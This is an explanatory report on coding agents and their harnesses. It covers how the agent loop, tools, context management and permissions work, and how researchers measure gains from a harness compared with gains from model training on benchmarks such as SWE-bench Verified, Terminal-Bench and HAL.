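# Agent Harnesses, Coding Agents and Skills Files as a Source of AI Capability Gains

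## How a coding agent works

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to do programming work. It reads the files of a software project, changes them, runs commands and responds to the results, with little or no human help between actions. Well-known examples are Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI and the open-source OpenCode. Each consists of a model and a harness. The model is a neural network whose weights stay fixed once training ends. The harness is the ordinary software around the model. It sends the model text, carries out the actions specified in the model's output and keeps a record of what has happened. Many researchers call the harness a "scaffold". *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven such systems, describes an agent as the sum of a model and a harness.

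A coding agent combines a model with a harness, and developers can change either without changing the other. When an agent improves, the gain may therefore come from the model's training, the harness, or how well the two work together. The source matters because training a new model is slow and expensive, while one engineer can rewrite part of a harness in an afternoon. Researchers disagree about where the gains come from, and their evidence is hard to interpret without some idea of what a harness does.

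### Tokens, context windows and tool calls

A language model takes in text and produces text. Software first splits the input into tokens, which are often short words or parts of longer ones, and assigns each an integer. The model then produces its reply one token at a time. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an OpenAI engineer's account of how Codex works, defines the context window as the largest number of tokens a model can use in one call. Both input and output count toward this limit. Some current models have windows of a million tokens.

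The model has no memory between calls. Anything that should influence its next reply must be in the text of that call, so the harness resends the history each time.

The model cannot run commands itself, so the harness includes in the prompt a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it accepts. The model makes a tool call by writing a request in the agreed format (for example, the shell tool with the command `cat README.md`). The harness then runs the command and adds the output to the next prompt. When an agent runs tests, the model only writes a line of text that names the command. The harness controls where the command runs, for how long, and how much of its output goes back to the model.

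### One bug fix, step by step

Suppose a developer opens a terminal in the code directory of an online store and types, "The checkout adds shipping twice on large orders. Fix it."

The harness first builds a prompt. According to Bolin, the Codex prompt contains instructions written for the particular model, the tool definitions, a note on which folders the agent may write to, the text of any instruction files in the project, the current directory and, last, the developer's request. A ten-word request therefore reaches the model as part of a prompt thousands of tokens long.

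The model replies with a tool call to search the source folder for the word "shipping". The harness runs the search, appends the request and the matching lines to the history, and calls the model again. The prompt now contains the name of a promising file, and the model requests that file. On the third call, the model requests an edit, giving a passage to replace and the new text. The harness finds the passage in the file and replaces it. If the passage had occurred twice or not at all, many harnesses would have returned an error message and let the model try again.

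On the fourth call, the model requests a run of the test suite. One test fails, and the harness adds the failure message to the history. The model requests a second edit and another test run, and every test passes. It then writes a sentence for the developer. Because this reply contains no tool call, the harness stops, prints the sentence and returns control to the developer.

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, part of the documentation for building on Claude Code, describes a similar repair in four rounds. The agent first runs the tests, then reads two files, then makes an edit and reruns the tests, and finally reports. Anthropic calls each round a turn, but Bolin uses "turn" for all the work from the user's message to the final answer, which may involve hundreds of tool calls. To avoid confusion, this report uses "step" for one model call, usually followed by one or more tool calls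 whose output goes back to the model.

Because the harness resends earlier tokens at every step, the total sent grows much faster than the prompt itself. If the first prompt has *P* tokens and every step adds *d* more, then *n* steps send *nP* + *dn*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens in total, and the second term grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. With a first prompt of 10,000 tokens and 2,000 more per step, the 50th prompt is 108,000 tokens long, but the harness has sent 2.95 million in total. Providers reduce the computation this requires with prompt caching, which reuses work for any opening stretch of the prompt that has not changed since an earlier call. Bolin writes that with cache hits, sampling the model scales linearly instead of quadratically. The match must be exact, and an early version of Codex lost the benefit because it listed some tools in an inconsistent order. The harness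 can therefore change the cost of a task even when the resulting code is the same.

### The parts of a harness

Two 2026 studies describe how coding agents are built. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) compares thirteen open-source agents on twelve points of design, citing files and line numbers. It excludes Claude Code because Anthropic distributes it without published source. Barbaste and colleagues include Claude Code, but they worked from a copy of the source that circulated in March 2026, so their account may lag behind the product. Both studies show how much harnesses differ, but neither measures performance, so they leave open how much the differences matter.

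**The system prompt** is the text that the harness puts at the start of every call to the model. Pi, a deliberately small open-source harness, uses 30 to 40 lines. OpenCode has nine base prompts and chooses one based on the model's name. Six of the eleven systems that Barbaste and colleagues read warn the model, in similar words, against doing more than the user requested. However, a prompt can't enforce its own instructions. According to the description of OpenCode's edit tool, the model will get an error if it edits a file without reading it first, but the researchers found no code that tracks whether it has read the file.

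**Tools** range in number from none to more than a hundred. Aider, one of the oldest systems, has none that the model can call: the user picks the files, and the harness extracts edits from the model's reply. Moatless Tools, a research agent, has 37. The kinds of tools vary less. Rombaut finds that every agent that lets the model choose its actions offers some way to read, search, edit and execute. Agents differ more in how they find the relevant code. Most have the model run plain text searches. Some of the research agents in Rombaut's sample build an index or a graph of the code beforehand, and one of them searches by vector embeddings, which are numerical summaries of meaning. Barbaste and colleagues found no embedding search over code in any of the eleven systems they studied, a sample weighted towards products in daily use.

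**The loop and its stopping rule** are mostly simple. Seven of the thirteen agents Rombaut studied use the plain cycle from the shipping example as their main structure. At one extreme, Agentless has no agent loop. It runs ten fixed stages, generates a batch of candidate patches and picks one by majority vote. At the other extreme, Moatless Tools can search a tree of possible actions using the kind of algorithm found in game-playing programs. Eleven of the thirteen agents combine more than one such pattern.

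Under the simplest stopping rule, the loop ends when the model stops requesting tools, even if the bug remains. Harnesses add different checks and limits to this rule. Hermes, from Nous Research, can reject a final answer if the model has changed code without producing new evidence that the code works. Gemini CLI, Google's agent, aborts after five identical tool calls and caps a session at 100 turns by default. OpenCode has no default cap, but asks the user what to do after three identical calls in a row. The same model can therefore get quite different amounts of time on a hard task, depending on the harness.

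**Context management** determines what stays in the context window as the history grows. Seven of the eleven systems use compaction, in which a model summarises the older part of the history once the whole passes some threshold. Claude Code starts when the history comes within 13,000 tokens of filling the usable window, and afterwards restores up to five files. Gemini CLI starts at half the model's limit and keeps the latest 30 percent word for word. Codex can call an OpenAI service whose output includes an encrypted item that only OpenAI's servers can read. After compaction, the same model on the same task works from different text in each harness. Anthropic warns that instructions from early in a conversation may not survive, and advises developers to put lasting rules in a file that the harness sends with every request.

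**Permissions** determine which tool calls run immediately, which need a person's approval and which are refused. Codex backs its rules with sandboxes that the operating system enforces on Linux, macOS and Windows. OpenCode relies on rules alone. Pi runs every call with the user's own rights because, according to its documentation, users could mistake a partial sandbox for a real security boundary. When an agent runs unattended and a call is refused, the model receives the refusal as the tool's output and has to find another way.

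**Subagents** are additional model instances that an agent starts to handle part of a task. In Claude Code, each subagent has its own context window, starts without the parent's conversation, and returns only its final answer, so it can read forty files and add only one paragraph to the parent's history. Nine of the eleven systems support some form of subagent, counting an add-on for Pi. Anthropic also offers experimental "agent teams", which are separate sessions that share a task list and can message one another.

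**Instruction files** are standing notes that a project's developers write for the agent, such as how to run the tests or which folders to leave alone. They are usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, and the harness loads them when work begins. Codex joins all the AGENTS.md files it finds between the top of the project and the current folder, so that the most specific advice comes last. Nine of the eleven systems also support skills, which are folders built around a SKILL.md file of step-by-step guidance. The agent loads a skill only when it is relevant to the task.

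### From one shell tool to a full product

A team from Princeton and Stanford built mini-SWE-agent to show how little of this a working agent needs. Its core is about 100 lines of Python, and the logic fits in a few:

```
history = [system prompt, task]
repeat:
    stop if over the step, cost or time limit
    reply = model(history)
    add reply to history
    for each command in reply:
        run it in a new shell
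        stop if it submits the work
        add its output to history
```

The model has one tool, a shell called bash, which it uses to search, edit and run tests with ordinary commands. There is no compaction, so the run fails if the history outgrows the context window. The table compares this setup with three full products, as Barbaste and colleagues found them in July 2026 (for Claude Code, in the March copy).

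| | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code | Codex | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code, roughly | 5,000 | over 500,000 | 1.1 million | 578,000 |
| Built-in tools | 1 | 43 | 25–30 | 17 |
| How it edits files | shell commands | exact replacement of a unique passage | its own patch format | patch format for GPT models, text replacement for others |
| When the window fills | run fails | summary, some files restored | summary, locally or on OpenAI's servers | summary that updates the previous one |
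| Safeguards | run limits, optional container | rules, a model as classifier, user approval, optional sandbox | rules, a model as reviewer, built-in sandbox | rules and user approval |
| Subagents | none | yes, can start their own | yes, in a tree of threads | yes, nesting off by default |

The line counts overstate the gap. About three-fifths of OpenCode's non-test code is for its terminal, web and desktop interfaces, and Codex has a large voice component that no coding benchmark uses. Barbaste and colleagues note that the small harness's reported benchmark scores are in the same range as those of much larger ones. But the scores come from different models and dates, so they cannot show how much the extra components improve performance.

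Changing the model in a coding agent can also change part of the harness, which makes it hard to compare models inside "the same" harness. OpenCode gives GPT models a copy of Codex's patch tool in place of the ordinary edit and write tools. Codex fetches its system prompt for each model from OpenAI's servers, so OpenAI can change the agent's instructions without releasing a new version of Codex.

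Harnesses also change quickly. Rombaut documented a tool that Gemini CLI's model used to save notes for later sessions. By July 2026 the tool was gone, as stated in the system prompt. The French company Mistral replaced the editing tool in its agent, Mistral Vibe, between April and July. A result for a named product therefore applies to the version tested, and papers do not always report which version that was.

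### A short history

The basic loop that coding agents run predates the products. In October 2022 Shunyu Yao and colleagues described ReAct, in which a model alternates between written reasoning and actions, reading the result of each action before taking the next. AutoGPT, an open-source program released in March 2023, ran GPT-4 in such a loop to pursue a goal the user chose. In spring 2024 a Princeton group released SWE-agent, which gave the model commands designed for viewing, searching and editing code. In *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a 2026 survey of agent design, Guo, Hao and colleagues credit SWE-agent with the first experimental evidence that a better interface helps an unchanged model.

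The command-line products arrived in 2025: Claude Code (February), Codex CLI (April), Gemini CLI (June) and OpenCode. The phrase "harness engineering" came into use only in February 2026. By July 2026, Barbaste and colleagues had found more than two dozen actively maintained harnesses beyond the ones they studied.

### How SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench pose and grade a task

Much of the evidence on harnesses consists of pass rates, the share of a benchmark's tasks that an agent solves. Two benchmarks are used especially often.

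SWE-bench draws its tasks from real bug reports and feature requests on GitHub for 12 open-source Python projects. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks that human annotators, in a project with OpenAI, checked for clear descriptions, correct tests and solvability. The agent receives the text of the report and a copy of the project as it stood before a human developer fixed the problem, but no list of the relevant files. EvalScope, an evaluation toolkit, runs the agent in a container, a sealed-off environment with the project's software installed, and collects its changes as a patch when it finishes.

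The evaluation software applies the agent's patch and runs tests that came with the human developer's fix. The agent does not receive these tests, so it can pass every test it wrote for itself and still fail. The tests fall into two groups. The first group failed before the human fix and passed after it, so it checks whether the patch solves the problem. The second group passed both before and after, so it checks that the patch broke nothing else. The agent solves the task only if every test in both groups passes. Each task is worth 0.2 percentage points, with no partial credit.

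Terminal-Bench, which researchers at Stanford University and the Laude Institute released in 2025, covers command-line work more broadly, including compiling a Linux kernel, setting up a web server and recovering a password from an archive. Each task consists of a written instruction, a container, a time limit, a set of tests and a reference solution that shows the task can be done. The tests run at the end and check only the container's final state, such as whether the server responds or the right file exists. Version 2.0 has 89 tasks, so each is worth about 1.1 percentage points in a single run of the benchmark. The time limit affects comparisons because a slow harness can fail a task it would have completed with more time.

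The software that runs a benchmark is also called a harness, but it tests a whole agent, including the harness that lets the model act.

The main SWE-bench Verified leaderboard accepts any system, from a simple loop to one that makes several attempts and reviews them, so a score there reflects both the model and the harness. To compare models alone, the SWE-bench team keeps a second, "bash only" leaderboard on the same 500 tasks, where every model runs in the same harness, mini-SWE-agent. Its scores don't show how a model would have done in a harness that suited it better.

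## How to measure a gain that does not come from training

The "bash only" leaderboard fixes the harness and varies the model. To estimate what the harness adds, researchers can instead fix the model and vary the harness. The result can mislead if the new harness also uses more resources on each task, or if it happens to suit the one model tested. Researchers also disagree about which gains count as separate from training.

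### What counts as separate from training

Under the strictest definition, a gain does not come from training if the model's weights stay the same. Examples include gains from a new system prompt, a better edit tool or a second attempt at the task. Many researchers instead use "training" to mean only pre-training, the long first run on a very large body of text. They call everything later an "enhancement", including fine-tuning, a shorter round of further training that does change the weights.

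The two readings can give very different answers. METR (2024), a group that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, ran versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks, such as building a small web server or repairing a broken one. In METR's simplest harness the raw pre-trained model succeeded about 5 percent of the time. The June 2023 release, after OpenAI's post-training, reached about 30 percent. METR then added tools, rewrote prompts and had a reward model pick the best of eight proposed actions at every step. This brought success to 38 percent, and the last 8 points were not statistically significant. On the loose reading, enhancements account for some 33 points. On the strict reading they account for 8 at most, and even some of those may depend on training, since METR made the reward model by fine-tuning GPT-4 on human ratings. (METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, which probably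 exaggerates OpenAI's share.)

Developers can also move a gain from the harness into the weights by training a model to do unaided what it could previously do only with help. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026), student models the same size as their teachers performed worse than the teachers did with a harness. Larger students, longer written reasoning and simpler harnesses narrowed or closed the gap. The paper also gives a theoretical reason for the gap. If a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is true, a harness that runs a search procedure can compute things that a model cannot compute after only a short chain of reasoning. Some harness gains are therefore temporary, while others may last until models get bigger or reason for longer.

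### Compute-equivalent gain

Five points on a maths benchmark and five points on a coding benchmark are not the same amount of progress. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, looked for a common unit and chose training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. They define the compute-equivalent gain of a technique in four steps:

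1. Take a model trained with compute *C* and measure its performance, *p*, without the technique.
2. Measure the performance, *q*, of a model trained with the same compute and using the technique.
3. Estimate *C′*, the training compute that a model without the technique would need to reach *q*.
4. Divide. The compute-equivalent gain is *C′*/*C*.

A gain of 5 means the technique improves performance on that benchmark as much as training with five times the compute would. The definition assumes that developers spend the compute on each model as efficiently as possible.

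Davidson and colleagues applied this to five types of technique, using the loose reading of "separate". The table gives one example of each type, with its costs.

| Type | Example | Changes weights? | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as share of training compute | Inference cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer, a model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | yes | above 20 on facts, maths and dates | about 0.1% | unchanged |
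| Prompting | chain of thought, which has the model reason step by step | no | above 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10 times |
| Scaffolding | LATS, an agent that searches a tree of attempts | no | above 10 on HumanEval | none | about 80 times |
| Solution choice | a verifier that rates 100 candidate answers | yes, to make the verifier | above 26 on a maths benchmark | about 0.05% | 200 times |
| Data | a small model fine-tuned on a larger model's explanations | yes | about 10 on a range of benchmarks | about 2.5% | unchanged |

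Only the prompting and scaffolding examples leave all weights unchanged. Solution choice can too, for instance when the harness takes a majority vote among answers. Toolformer, in the tools row, needed fine-tuning to learn its tools, but a developer who adds a tool to Codex or OpenCode today usually just describes it in the prompt.

Most of the "above" signs come from a shortcut. Few papers train a whole series of models, so Davidson and colleagues looked for cases in which a small model with the technique beat a large model without it. The gain must then be at least the ratio of the two models' training compute. Toolformer beat GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much compute to train. On question answering, the same method gives a ratio of only 7, and on translation Toolformer showed no significant gain, even though its tools included a translator. A technique's compute-equivalent gain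 therefore depends on the benchmark.

Where the shortcut fails, one can assume that scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 added 15 points for roughly ten times the compute. LATS beat an earlier agent by 39 points, which would be equivalent to increasing compute by a factor of 10^(39/15), or about 400. But the line is based on only two points, and Davidson and colleagues call the result very uncertain.

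Davidson and colleagues acknowledge other limits of their method. They ran no experiments and took all their results from other researchers' papers, and those researchers had reason to pick benchmarks that favored their own techniques. Many of the gains are narrow. The combined effect of several techniques is unknown, though Davidson and colleagues suspect diminishing returns. Some of the large models were also poorly trained for their size, which makes it too easy for a smaller model to beat them. When they repeated the chain-of-thought estimate with data from newer models, they got between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight datasets, far below the original estimate of 9. On the eighth, the formula gave 0.05, which would mean that chain of thought did great harm, but it raised the larger model's score there by more than 10 points. The formula failed because the larger model had scored worse than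 the smaller one, so the comparison with extra compute made no sense.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) summarized the main finding for policymakers as a gain equivalent to using about five times the pre-training resources, for under 1 percent of the cost. The 1 percent covers implementing a technique but not running it, and running it is the main expense for LATS or the verifier.

The measure works especially badly for coding agents. A bare model can't open a file or run a test, so no amount of training compute would let it match an agent on Terminal-Bench, and *C′* does not exist. Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing two agent designs instead. That works, but the result depends heavily on the starting design, so anyone who quotes a harness gain should state the baseline. In *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models improve a harness, the mean gain on Terminal-Bench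 (on a normalised scale) was 0.309 from a stub that solved nothing, 0.132 from a simple shell loop and 0.019 from OpenCode.

The gain can also depend on the model's scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which concerns training methods, replaces the single multiplier with a function *f*(*C*). Training with the better method and compute *C*/*f*(*C*) matches training with the older method and compute *C*. If *f* changes with *C*, we can infer little about a large model from a gain measured on a small one. Davidson and colleagues had avoided extrapolating across scales for the same reason.

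### From single techniques to a yearly rate

In March 2024, Lifland, Becker and Campos tried to turn these figures into a trend. They wrote *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* for SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI risks. They wanted to know how fast a model might improve after someone steals it or its developer publishes its weights, because people may keep finding better ways to use it for years.

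They adjusted each published gain to an imagined "average task" and guessed how well each technique would stack on earlier ones. To combine the five types, they sorted the totals from largest to smallest, *G*₀ to *G*₄, and computed

*G*₀ × *G*₁^*M* × *G*₂^(*M*²) × *G*₃^(*M*³) × *G*₄^(*M*⁴)

where *M* is a "composability constant" that they set to 0.6, largely by judgment. Their totals for late 2023 were 169 for data, 161 for solution choice, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolding and 16 for tools. With these, the formula gives a combined gain of about 45,000. Set *M* to 0.3 and it gives about 1,200; set it to 0.8 and it gives 2.4 million. The yearly rate is less sensitive but still varies a lot, from 4-fold to 40-fold, with a central estimate of tenfold.

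Lifland and colleagues rightly asked readers not to take the number too seriously. The two largest totals rest mostly on fine-tuning, so the number doesn't measure a harness trend. It also doesn't hold inference spending constant, which they thought probably had a large effect. They had meant to exclude techniques that raise inference cost more than a hundredfold, but LATS's creators confirmed to them that it needs about 168 times the compute of a single answer, twice the earlier estimate. The data Lifland and colleagues collected also weaken the original case for LATS's gain of "above 10", which relies on GPT-3.5 with LATS beating plain GPT-4 on HumanEval. GPT-3.5 with LATS scored 86.9 percent, while four papers had measured plain GPT-4 at 67, 80, 82 and 87 percent.

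The forecast was preparation for experiments, and it ended by recommending that future work mostly track raw performance. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) predicts benchmark scores directly, with separate forecasts for low and high elicitation (the effort put into getting the best out of a model). Lifland returned to the tenfold figure in *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* (May 2025) and advised taking it "very lightly". His best guess for all software progress, including better training methods, was 6.3-fold a year, which is lower than the tenfold figure for just one part of that progress. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a "purported" threefold yearly gain from post-training enhancements.

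Newer estimates in units of compute mostly measure gains that do come from training. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025) puts the gain from early reasoning models at around tenfold on three maths and science benchmarks, but developers produce such models by further training. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the training compute needed for a given level of capability fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025, without separating pre-training from post-training.

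*TasteVal* (2026) comes closer to isolating a harness. It measures how well AI systems choose machine-learning experiments. With a changed scaffold, Anthropic's Opus 5.0 was 1.38 times as compute-efficient as the same model at its highest reasoning setting, which equals about 1.4 months of progress on the paper's trend. The 95 percent interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain. The total cost rose by 53 percent. The multiplier describes the research the AI carried out, so it isn't directly comparable with Davidson and colleagues' figures.

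### Comparing at equal cost

The 53 percent matters because a model can often do better just by trying again. An invented example shows how this can mislead. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks. In a simple harness, a model always solves 30 of them, solves another 40 half the time, and never solves the last 30. With one attempt at each task, it solves 50 on average and costs $1 per task. After a developer adds planning and self-review to the harness, the model solves 62 at $3 per task, an apparent gain of 12 points.

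But for $3 the old harness could have made three attempts. If a test shows which attempt works, three attempts solve 30 + 40 × (1 − 0.5³) = 65 tasks, 3 more than the new harness. If the old harness must pick an attempt at random, it still solves only 50, and the new harness keeps its 12-point gain. So a fair comparison gives both harnesses the same budget and the same information about whether an answer is right. On SWE-bench, coding agents never have access to the tests that decide their score, so they can't use those tests to choose an attempt.

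Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, made this comparison for LATS and two other agents on the 164 short programming problems of HumanEval. They compared the agents with several simple alternatives, including "warming", which asks the model up to five times, with slightly more randomness each time, until its answer passes the example tests supplied with the problem. They ran each agent and each alternative five times. Warming was not significantly less accurate than the best agent. LATS, the technique with a compute-equivalent gain "above 10", had no clear advantage over warming and cost over 50 times as much.

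Two later papers reach similar conclusions. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) finds that repeated sampling outperforms two well-known methods in which a model criticises and revises its own answers, when each method uses the same number of tokens. The models tested had 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (2026) reports that independent attempts beat SWE-agent on competitive programming at a fixed budget. I doubt either result applies to repairing a large codebase, where an agent has to find out what the code does before it can attempt a fix.

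*When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* limits its claim to self-contained problems. Kapoor and colleagues similarly leave open whether reflection and debugging help on harder tasks, such as those in SWE-bench.

When harnesses are compared at equal budgets, the budget can be measured in dollars, compute or tokens. Kapoor and colleagues recommend dollars for someone choosing a product, because that is what the buyer pays, and compute for scientific comparisons, because prices change. Tokens are a poor proxy for either when a harness makes good use of prompt caching. In its GPT-4 experiment, METR instead allowed 500,000 tokens per task, enough for performance to level off, so that a harness could not score higher merely by running longer. Some harness gains lower the cost without improving accuracy. On HotpotQA, Kapoor and colleagues tuned prompts for both cost and accuracy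 and cut the running cost by 53 percent for GPT-3.5 and 41 percent for Llama-3-70B, with similar accuracy.

Researchers should fix costs before comparing harnesses, because looking them up afterwards doesn't show whether extra spending caused the better scores. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), the higher a harness scored on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, the more it cost. Extra inference may have caused the better scores, but success can also increase spending, because an agent that gets past a level has more of the game left to play.

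Even with an equal budget, a gain may come from developers fitting the harness to the benchmark. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) splits the gain from automatic harness rewriting into overfitting, extra inference and a remainder, which is the most that could carry over to other tasks. Across 21 settings with significant gains, overfitting and extra inference explained a large share of the gain.

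### When the effect depends on the model

Now suppose that budgets are equal and nobody has tuned anything to the test. Two harnesses run the same two models on the same tasks, with these invented pass rates, in percent:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness A | 50 | 60 | 55 |
| Harness B | 40 | 70 | 55 |

Harnesses A and B tie on average, but A scores 10 points higher with Model 1 and B scores 10 points higher with Model 2. Statisticians call this an interaction. Reporting only the averages would suggest that the harness makes no difference, and testing only one model would favor a harness that does worse with the other. The gap between the models also depends on the harness, with Model 2 leading by 10 points in A and by 30 in B.

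When the model and harness interact, there may also be no single answer to how much of an improvement came from the harness. Say a company moves from Model 1 in harness A to Model 2 in harness B, and its pass rate rises from 50 to 70. If we change the model first, each change adds 10 points. If we change the harness first, the new harness lowers the pass rate by 10 points and the new model raises it by 30. Averaging over both orders, a method known as the Shapley value, attributes all 20 points to the model and none to the harness. This is a convention for dividing the gain, so a share of zero doesn't mean that the harness is unimportant.

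Interactions between model and scaffold do occur. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) measured them in a controlled test, and *Model or Scaffold?* (2026), which splits leaderboard scores statistically, finds that the particular pairing always contributes something. Precise estimates are difficult because an interaction is a difference between two differences. With 100 tasks and pass rates near 50 percent, each cell of the table has a standard error of about 5 points, and the 20-point interaction has a standard error of about 10 points if the four results are independent. Using the same tasks in every cell helps, but in a small study a few tasks can still change the result. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), one scaffold tripled the gap between two Claude models, but with 15 tasks per cell, this was an increase from one task to three.

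The choice of scale can also create an interaction. A harness might lift a weak model from 40 to 60 percent and a strong one from 90 to 95. The benefit shrinks from 20 points to 5, but the odds (the ratio of successes to failures) roughly double in both cases. Wang and Huang (2026) encountered this problem in *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, which tested five harnesses with four small models. With the largest model, the best two harnesses got full marks on eight of 18 tasks, which left little room for a difference and made the harness effect seem to decline with size. Another harness, which the small models could hardly operate, made the effect seem to rise. Wang and Huang conclude that their data cannot settle whether the effect rises or falls with model size.

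## Leaderboard evidence: one model in several harnesses

Public leaderboards are the largest source of comparisons of the same model in different harnesses, because any developer can enter an existing model in a new harness. The argument that the harness matters about as much as the model relies mainly on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where developers submit their own agents, and the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), where Princeton researchers run each model in several harnesses themselves.

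### The spread on Terminal-Bench 2.0

*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026), a paper on rewriting harnesses automatically, compiles the leaderboard's pass rates, in percent, for two Anthropic models, the large Claude Opus 4.6 and the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Terminus 2 is the benchmark team's simple baseline harness.

| Harness | Opus 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| ForgeCode | 81.8 | – |
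| Capy | 75.3 | – |
| Terminus-KIRA | 74.7 | 33.7 |
| MAYA-V2 | 72.1 | – |
| TongAgents | 71.9 | – |
| Droid | 69.9 | – |
| Mux | 66.5 | – |
| Terminus 2 | 62.9 | 28.3 |
| Claude Code | 58.0 | 27.5 |
| Goose | – | 35.5 |
| mini-SWE-agent | – | 29.8 |
| OpenHands | – | 13.9 |

The gap between the best and worst harness is 23.8 points for Opus and 21.6 for Haiku. Switching to a better model often adds less. Moving from Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic's mid-sized model, to Opus 4.6 added 6.1 points in Claude Code and 14.9 in Terminus 2, according to figures in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*. Opus 4.6 in ForgeCode also matched a newer model, GPT-5.5, in its maker's harness, Codex. Codex with GPT-5.5 was the top entry in late April 2026, at 82.0 percent, according to Codesota's *Terminal-Bench 2* (2026).

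The worst Opus entry, however, is 22.5 points above the best Haiku entry, and Opus leads by 30 to 41 points in the three harnesses that ran both models. Whether the harness matters as much as the model therefore depends on which models are compared. Comparing the range across nine harnesses with the gap between two models is also a little unfair, because a range tends to grow as entries are added. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *Benchmarks as Software* that the paper that introduced Terminal-Bench 2.0 found that the harness matters less than the model on average.

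### Eighteen models on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard

HAL covers coding, web browsing, scientific work and customer service, and it records cost as well as accuracy. On each benchmark, it typically runs a model in both a specialist harness and the HAL Generalist Agent, which is the same on every benchmark. In the generalist, the model acts only by writing Python code. To search the web, for example, it must write and run a program that does so.

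Gundlach, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Just a Wrapper? How Much Do Scaffolds Matter?*, analysed HAL's results for 18 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek. They first converted each score *p* into its logit, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is the logarithm of the odds of success. This stretches the scale near its ends, so that a move from 94 to 95 percent counts almost five times as much as a move from 50 to 51. They then fitted a baseline regression:

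logit(score) = benchmark term + *b* × log(cost) + error

The baseline has an adjusted R² of 0.519, so benchmark and cost explain about half of the variation, after a penalty for the number of terms. Gundlach and colleagues then added a term for each model and, in a separate fit, a term for each harness. The harness terms raised adjusted R² more. They added the terms in steps because most harnesses appear on only one benchmark, so a single regression might have credited a harness for results that were due to an easy benchmark. When they added models and harnesses one after the other, the order made little difference.

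This is the most direct support for the view that harnesses matter as much as models, but the design probably favors the harness. Better models tend to cost more per token, so the cost term may absorb part of a model's contribution before the model terms are added. Each specialist harness has a term that only has to fit its own benchmark, while each model has a single term for browsing, coding and customer service. If a model codes well and browses badly, the difference is counted as error. The result also depends on which models and harnesses were included. Adding much weaker models would have raised the models' share, and removing an awkward harness would have lowered the harnesses' share.

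Gundlach and colleagues plotted the best accuracy available at each price for each harness. On CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers using the papers' code, a specialist harness could, in the most extreme cases, reach the same accuracy as a generalist harness for about a hundredth of the cost. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls about tenfold a year, so a hundredfold gap equals roughly two years of progress. The curves pool several models, so the cheapest way to reach a given accuracy may use a different model in each harness.

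Specialist harnesses raised accuracy on most benchmarks, though some did so only by using many more tokens. On ScienceAgentBench, the specialist harness made every model both cheaper and more accurate. On GAIA, a set of research questions that often require browsing, switching from the generalist harness to the Open Deep Research harness helped some models and hurt others. Gundlach and colleagues found about as many switches with mixed effects like this as switches that helped every model.

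Mixed effects like those on GAIA change the ranking of models. Kendall's τ measures agreement between two rankings, from 1 for identical to −1 for reversed. The chance that two models keep their order is (1 + τ)/2. On GAIA τ was 0.17, so a pair of models kept its order about 58 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. On SciCode, a scientific coding benchmark, the rankings mostly stayed the same. On CORE-Bench Hard, the correlation between results in the specialist harness CORE-Agent and those in Claude Code was negative, but it rests on few cases because only Claude models ran in both.

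Gundlach and colleagues call their work a first pass, and Claude Opus carried out the analysis under their guidance. Their main caveat is that most results are relative to the HAL generalist, and a baseline without tool calls would have made the other harnesses "look comparatively amazing". They also warn that specialist harnesses may be overfitted to their benchmarks. They can't tell from their data how much tools, prompts and memory each contribute, or whether harnesses are improving over time.

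### Sixty-four pairs

Donahue (2026), in *The Harness Moves the Score*, counted 64 cases in which the same model appears on the same leaderboard in two harnesses. Across nine benchmarks, the median gap between the two scores is 15.6 points, and 39 percent of the gaps are at least 20 points. The largest gap, 48 points, is on SWE-bench Verified Mini, a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, where OpenAI's o4-mini at its low reasoning setting solved 6 percent of tasks in the HAL generalist harness and 54 percent in SWE-agent. On CORE-Bench Hard, Opus 4.5 scored 42.2 percent in CORE-Agent and 77.8 percent in Claude Code.

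Donahue's count is useful, but his method inflates the typical gap. For the pairs from SWE-bench's own leaderboards, he compared each model's lowest- and highest-scoring systems, which selects the widest gap available. He also ignored the direction of each difference, so noise can only raise the median. On a 50-task benchmark, two equally good harnesses with pass rates near 50 percent would show a median gap of about 7 points if their results were independent. The gap would be somewhat smaller in practice because both harnesses attempt the same tasks. Noise therefore doesn't explain most of the 31-point median gap on SWE-bench Verified Mini.

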